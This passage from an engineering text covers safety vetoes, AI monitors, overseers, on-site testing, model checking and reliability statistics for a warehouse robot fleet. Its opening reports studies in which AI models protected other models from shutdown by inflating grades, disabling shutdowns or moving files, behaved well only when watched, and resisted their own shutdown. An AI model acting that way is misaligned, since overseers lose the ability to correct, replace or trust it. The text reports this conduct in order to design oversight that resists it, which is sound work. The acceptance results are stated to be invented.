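The AI monitor might comply with every stop addressed to it and still fail to stop another robot. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, asked a model to grade another model or manage the files that contained it. If the first model did the job correctly, the second would be shut down or deleted. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other model without being asked, for example by inflating its grade, disabling the shutdown or moving its files to safety. Some behaved correctly only when they expected people to be monitoring them.

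How often a model disabled another model's shutdown depended on the model and on its past dealings with the other one. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and argued that its partner deserved an appeal. Models also responded differently to their own shutdown when a partner was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a partner and in 1% without.

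Ambiguous instructions are a weaker explanation here. Earlier work had identified stressing the importance of finishing a task as a main cause of self-preservation. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not do this. Her team does not know why the models behave this way.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication by another group, tested five of the models with about 50 runs per condition. It confirmed that models favour partners with a good record, but not how strongly, since its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original's by more than 20 percentage points. The models also protected a human colleague who was about to be fired roughly as much as an AI partner. Loyalty among AI systems is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a general reluctance to harm others fits better.

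Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that researchers warned AI overseers might hesitate to recommend shutdowns or report failures. This might also happen in the packing area, but the experiments did not test it. They involved deletion or dismissal, whereas a protective stop lasts a few seconds and deletes nothing.

A company could nevertheless recreate the conditions of the experiment by accident. For example, it might replace the humanoid's model after ten stops in a month, and the AI monitor might have access to that rule. Each stop would then bring the humanoid's model closer to deletion. The monitor should therefore report only what it detects, such as a person within 1 m of the humanoid, and a fixed program should turn that report into a stop. The monitor needs no information about the humanoid's past performance or what happens after a stop. People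 should decide whether to replace a model, using records from the scanners and safety controllers as well as the monitor's reports.

### Circuit breakers, overseers and quorums

Proposals for overseeing groups of AI agents often borrow from software engineering and organisations. ARC puts three layers around a robot. The first is testing its AI model. The other two are meant to cover what those tests leave out. The second is certification of the complete system, and the third governs what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The third layer matters in the packing area, where even a humanoid that has passed every test should not enter the arm cell while the technician is inside.

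**Circuit breakers** cut an agent off when a count reaches a limit, for example after three rejected plans in ten minutes. They don't require judging the agent's motives, and a simple program outside the model can do the counting. But they act only after several warning signs, so they cannot replace a mechanism that stops the first dangerous movement.

A badly chosen limit can also spread a shutdown through the group. Suppose three mobile robots each carry 20 totes an hour, and each has a breaker that trips at 28. If one robot drops out and the other two share its work, each has to carry 30, and both breakers trip. A breaker that counts near misses or rejected plans is less likely to cause this than one that counts work. Software breakers often let a request through after a while to test whether the fault has gone. On a robot, that would be an automatic restart, so a person should reset the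 breaker.

**Independent overseers** are separate agents that can stop others but cannot give them work. An overseer should have its own sensor, because if the humanoid's planner and the AI monitor share a camera, one dirty lens misleads both. It should also have a stop signal that the planner cannot block. If one administrator can change both the planner and the monitor, they count as a single party, as in the earlier analysis of routes around a veto.

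**Quorums** suit decisions that expand what robots may do, such as letting the humanoid use a new route, because waiting for agreement does little harm. These decisions should require the technician's approval as well as the agents' votes. As with the mobile robots' votes in the aisle, a quorum should not decide whether a robot stops for a person.

### Overseers that share a model

Three copies of one model make correlated errors. Suppose an overseer misses 1% of hazards in ordinary scenes but 90% in difficult ones, such as a person kneeling behind shrink-wrapped goods. If a tenth of hazards occur in difficult scenes, it misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 9.9% overall. The next table assumes that the same scenes are difficult for every copy and that the copies' errors are otherwise independent.

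| Overseers needed for a stop | Missed if all errors were independent | Missed by copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Any of two | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| Two of three | 2.7% | 9.7% |

Adding two more copies of the model reduces the misses only from 9.9% to 7.3%. This is a common-cause failure, as with identical scanners, but here the shared cause is the training. Adding one scanner instead would reduce the misses to about 1%, if it missed 10% of people and its misses were independent of the model's.

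Models from different companies may share weaknesses too. In the peer-preservation study, all eight models, from several developers, protected other models. In the ASIMOV-2.0 comparison, every major model often broke physical constraints. Using a model from a second company is therefore weaker evidence of independence than using a sensor that works on a different physical principle.

An installer can measure the overlap by giving two overseers the same 1,000 staged hazards and counting how many both miss. If each misses 99 and their errors are independent, they should have about 10 misses in common. In the example above, two copies of one model would have about 81 in common. Two overseers with that much overlap should count as one vote.

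## Testing whether the vetoes work

A veto that looks sound in the design can fail once installed because someone connected the light curtain to the wrong input, or because arm B brakes more slowly with a full carton. The installer should test the robots on site before they start work, and the employer should verify the results. OSHA warns employers against simply trusting the installer or relying on a visual inspection.

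### The test procedure

The first step is to check every route by which a robot could be made to move, because a bypass would invalidate all later results. The technician removes the key from the gate switch. The installer then tries to move a robot into the docking zone by each route listed in the earlier bypass analysis, including the maintenance port and the robot's own control panel. If any robot moves, the test stops until the installer has closed that route.

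The second step is to measure stopping time and distance under the worst conditions. Arm B swings its heaviest carton at full speed and full reach, after an hour of work has warmed its brakes. The mobile robots carry full totes over the smoothest part of the floor. Timing starts when a test object enters the safeguard's field, since starting at the robot's stop input would leave out the sensor's response time. A padded dummy replaces the packer, and everyone stays out of reach.

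The installer then triggers each veto in each task phase. Twelve stop devices and the eleven phases in the earlier table of responses give up to 132 combinations, though some cannot occur. The installer should record which robots stopped and which kept moving. If the button on an undocked mobile robot halts arm A, the button's span of control is wrong. The humanoid needs the most trials while it picks and places, because simulated stops ended in a collision or a fall most often during that phase.

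Next, the installer cuts and delays each link. Unplugging a cable or switching off the wireless access point should make each robot stop or wait within its time limit. Delays are harder to detect because everything still seems to work. In *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026) simulated two vehicles that a central system sent to the same transfer point. The system's latest information listed the point as ready, but the machinery there was still moving. The second vehicle committed to the transfer after 12 seconds, and neither vehicle could finish. In another run, the first vehicle's sensors corrected the outdated information after 7 seconds, the system held the second vehicle back, and both transfers succeeded.

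This was a single simulated scenario, but it is a good reason to test with delayed messages as well as blocked ones. In the packing area, the installer can delay the "arms clear" signal by 1, 5 and 30 seconds and check whether fleet control sends a robot in based on old information.

The fifth step is to raise conflicting vetoes at the same time. For example, the installer cancels arm A's order just as something interrupts the cell's scanners, and checks that the protective stop takes priority over the exit. A mobile robot leaving the fire exit must still stop for a dummy in its path. Traffic conflicts also need tests, and Müller offers suitable layouts, including a corridor with no room to pass and a single narrow passage with space on both sides. The installer can build both from pallets and vary the number of robots and their starting points.

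Finally, the installer attempts unauthorized resets, such as closing the gate, wiping a sensor clean, switching the power off and on, replaying a recorded reset message and taping down the reset button. The robots must stay still every time. After a proper reset, they must still wait for a separate start command.

### Withdrawing authorization at random moments

A list of task phases includes only the moments the designer thought of. Gill-Lakhowal therefore recommends withdrawing a robot's authority at random times and comparing its behavior with the approved exit.

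A program should choose when each withdrawal happens, because a person tends to press the button when the robot is doing something interesting. For each withdrawal, the program checks whether the robot's movement stays within the limits of the approved exit and records the delay before the motors respond. Arm A fails the test if it puts an item into the carton instead of returning it to its tote.

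The briefer the awkward moments are, the more withdrawals the test needs. Suppose arm A takes 8 seconds to move an item, and for 0.2 seconds of that time the gripper has opened but the item has not settled. A withdrawal at a random point in the move has a 2.5% chance of falling in that interval, so the installer needs about 120 withdrawals for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

### Model checking

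Trials may miss a rare deadlock. Suppose two robots deadlock only if they request the same zone within a tenth of a second of each other, which happens once in 5,000 dockings. A trial with 500 dockings has only about a 10% chance of producing the deadlock.

Model checking can find a deadlock, a state with unfinished work and no possible next step, however rare it is. It automates the kind of check done earlier by hand on the two arms' 16 combinations. The software tries every permitted step from the starting state, then does the same from each new state until it finds no more. It also lists the steps that led to the deadlock, so the designer can see what to change.

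Czejdo, Daszczuk and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation of Multiple Autonomous Robots and Analysis of Their Swarm Behavior*, give a very small example. Two robots start in side rooms and have to swap places through a central room. Each room holds one robot, and a robot must reserve the next room before leaving its own. Counting only the robots' positions, the search finds three states:

| State | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Possible next steps |
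|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | West room | East room | Robot 1 enters the centre (state 2), or robot 2 does (state 3) |
| 2 | Centre | East room | None |
| 3 | West room | Centre | None |

States 2 and 3 are deadlocks, so the robots can never swap. If each side room could hold two robots, the deadlocks would disappear.

A robot can also get stuck without a deadlock. In another layout from the same paper, four robots patrol in a loop and a fifth waits to cross it. The four keep moving but may never leave a gap. So the designer should also have the software check that every robot is certain to reach its destination.

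Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, compared model checking with simulation for five robots whose paths crossed. When all five drove at 0.5 m/s and waited up to 1.5 seconds before looking for another path, the model checker found a possible collision. Three of the five simulations with the same settings had no collision. If each run has a 40% chance of a collision, there is an 8% chance that five runs will show none. With varied speeds and waiting times, the checker searched 19,264 states in about half a second and found no collision or deadlock.

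Such a result applies to the model, which may differ from the robots. Trinh and colleagues wrote both the model and the robot software by hand, and they describe translating between the two as error-prone. They also ran the software only in simulation. Checking larger fleets takes more computing, and a test with ten robots produced 434,615 states.

### Measures to report

| Measure | How to count it |
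|---|---|
| Missed stops | Hazards for which the robot stopped too late or not at all, out of all hazards presented |
| False stops per hour | Stops with no hazard present, per hour of normal operation |
| Time to halt | From the appearance of the hazard to standstill: 99th percentile and worst case |
| Deadlocks per shift | Every deadlock, including those that fleet control resolved by itself |
| Recovery time | From the stop to the return of normal work: median and worst case |

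The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of stops finish. Safety distances should depend on the worst case, but the percentile helps show whether a slow stop was rare or part of a pattern. Markaj and colleagues also propose measuring throughput, which would reveal a system that avoids deadlocks by keeping most robots waiting.

Missed and false stops need separate counts. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give the example of a driving monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two missed interventions and two false ones. If the log recorded only the total of four errors, nobody could tell whether all four were missed hazards. They show that even a cautious statistical method can give dangerously optimistic results when the log leaves out the type of error.

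False stops are harder to identify than missed ones. If the AI monitor stops the humanoid and nobody gets hurt, the stop may have prevented an accident or may have been unnecessary. To find out, someone has to use sensor data from before the stop to estimate what would have happened if the humanoid had kept moving. The log should therefore cover the seconds before each stop and include the software version.

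### What trials can prove

If a stop fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of at least one failure in n independent trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a veto fails 1% of the time, 300 independent trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. If they produce none, the installer can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 1%. More generally, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n.

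This is a modest result, because a 1% failure probability would still mean a missed stop every other shift, on average, if the packer reaches through the light curtain 50 times a shift. Smaller tests show even less. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites a claim that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. By the formula above, 14 runs give only 77% confidence, and reaching 90% takes 22 runs.

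The same formula applies to the time to halt. The slowest of 300 stops has a 95% chance of being slower than the true 99th percentile, while the slowest of ten has only about a 10% chance.

Repeating a failed series until it passes would undermine the result. A device that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing one series of 300 trials, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. After a failure, the installer should find and correct the cause before starting again from zero.

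The trials must also be independent. Three hundred reaches by the same dummy hand, at the same height and in the same light, are closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones. In Salako and Muhammad's worst-case calculation for an assessor who doubts independence, confidence first rose with the number of failure-free decisions and then fell towards zero, because a long run of successes might only mean that conditions had stayed easy. The installer should vary the height, speed, clothing and lighting between trials.

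Performance level d requires a dangerous failure rate below one in a million hours. If the rate λ is constant, the chance of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. For λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, T is about three million hours. Testing for that long would take about 340 years on the warehouse's single arm cell, or about four months on a thousand identical cells.

Stricter reliability targets are even harder to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Observing a single failure would take over a million years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough, because the last few appear so rarely. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing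 Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is relatively modest.

The evidence for level d therefore has to come mainly from component data and analysis. ISO/TR 13849-3, a technical report published in 2026, gives formulas for the dangerous failure rate of circuits with one or two channels. According to ISO's draft of the report, the inputs include each component's mean time to dangerous failure, how well the system detects its own faults, and the share of failures with a common cause. The formulas assume constant failure rates, so the designer has to check that that assumption is reasonable for parts that wear, such as brakes.

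Calculations and trials reveal different mistakes. The calculations hold only if the installer connected every part correctly, which a few trials can confirm. Neither reveals a hazard that the designer forgot, so an engineer who did not work on the design should review it, including the risk assessment and the wiring diagrams.

Learned software is harder to assess because it has no component data. Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out, so its faults are present from the start and appear only when a particular input triggers them. If the AI monitor passes 300 varied trials, the installer still can't rule out that it misses nearly 1% of hazards, which is far too many for it to replace a scanner.

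### Checks after changes

A test result applies only to the system that the installer tested. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant changes in the software or its surroundings. If the supplier updates the AI monitor's model, the 300 successful trials no longer count, though the installer can reuse the test scenes.

When the layout changes, the installer should remeasure the distances and check for blind spots, because a new shelf can hide a person from a scanner. A robot added to the fleet has to go through the whole procedure, and the deadlock search needs to include it. Even a copy of the arm cell elsewhere in the warehouse needs its own assessment. OSHA gives the example of two otherwise identical robots, one beside a wall and the other beside a walkway.

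A checksum of all the safety settings can quickly reveal unannounced changes. At acceptance, the installer records the checksum for each robot and safety controller. If the displayed checksum is different at the next inspection, somebody has changed a setting and the technician has to find out which one.

Worn brakes or a dirty scanner can keep a robot from stopping in time without changing its settings, so the checksum will still match. The technician should also repeat the stopping measurements at regular intervals and keep the results. If arm B's stopping time rises from 0.30 to 0.33 seconds over a year, the brakes may need attention before the arm exceeds its limit.

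### Acceptance of the packing area

The results below are invented, but the limits follow from the earlier examples where possible. The trial operation lasted 20 shifts of eight hours.

| Test | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes into the docking zone with the key removed | No robot moves | No movement by any of 9 routes | Pass |
| Mobile robot with full load, time to halt | 1.35 s | 99th percentile 1.27 s, worst 1.32 s | Pass |
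| Arm B with heaviest carton, time to halt | 0.36 s | 99th percentile 0.39 s, worst 0.42 s | **Fail** |
| Scanners on the docking side, missed stops | 0 in 300 trials | 0 in 300 | Pass |
| Wall-button link cut, time until braking begins | 0.40 s | Worst 0.37 s | Pass |
| Arm A, random withdrawals | All follow the approved exit | 120 of 120 | Pass |
| Unauthorized resets | None lifts a stop | 0 of 14 attempts | Pass |
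| False stops | 0.2 per hour | 20 in 160 hours (0.125 per hour) | Pass |
| Deadlocks | None in 20 shifts, none in the model | None in either | Pass |
| Recovery from a protective stop | 2 minutes | Median 25 s, worst 1 min 40 s | Pass |

Arm B failed because the designer had used the manufacturer's stopping time for a lighter carton. The light curtain is 800 mm from the arm's reach, which was enough for the planned response time of 0.40 seconds, which included a 0.04-second tolerance. The slowest measured stop took 0.42 seconds, so the response time with the tolerance is 0.46 seconds, and the required distance is 1600 × 0.46 + 150 = 886 mm.

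The installer could limit the arm's speed with heavy cartons, but chooses to move the curtain to 900 mm. The arm's stopping time stays the same, so the 300 stops don't need repeating. But the gap behind the curtain is now 100 mm wider, so the installer extends the field of the scanner that covers it, tests the scanner with the dummy in every part of the gap, and checks that the person at the reset button can still see the whole area. The installer then records the scanner's new checksum, and the employer signs off the cell.
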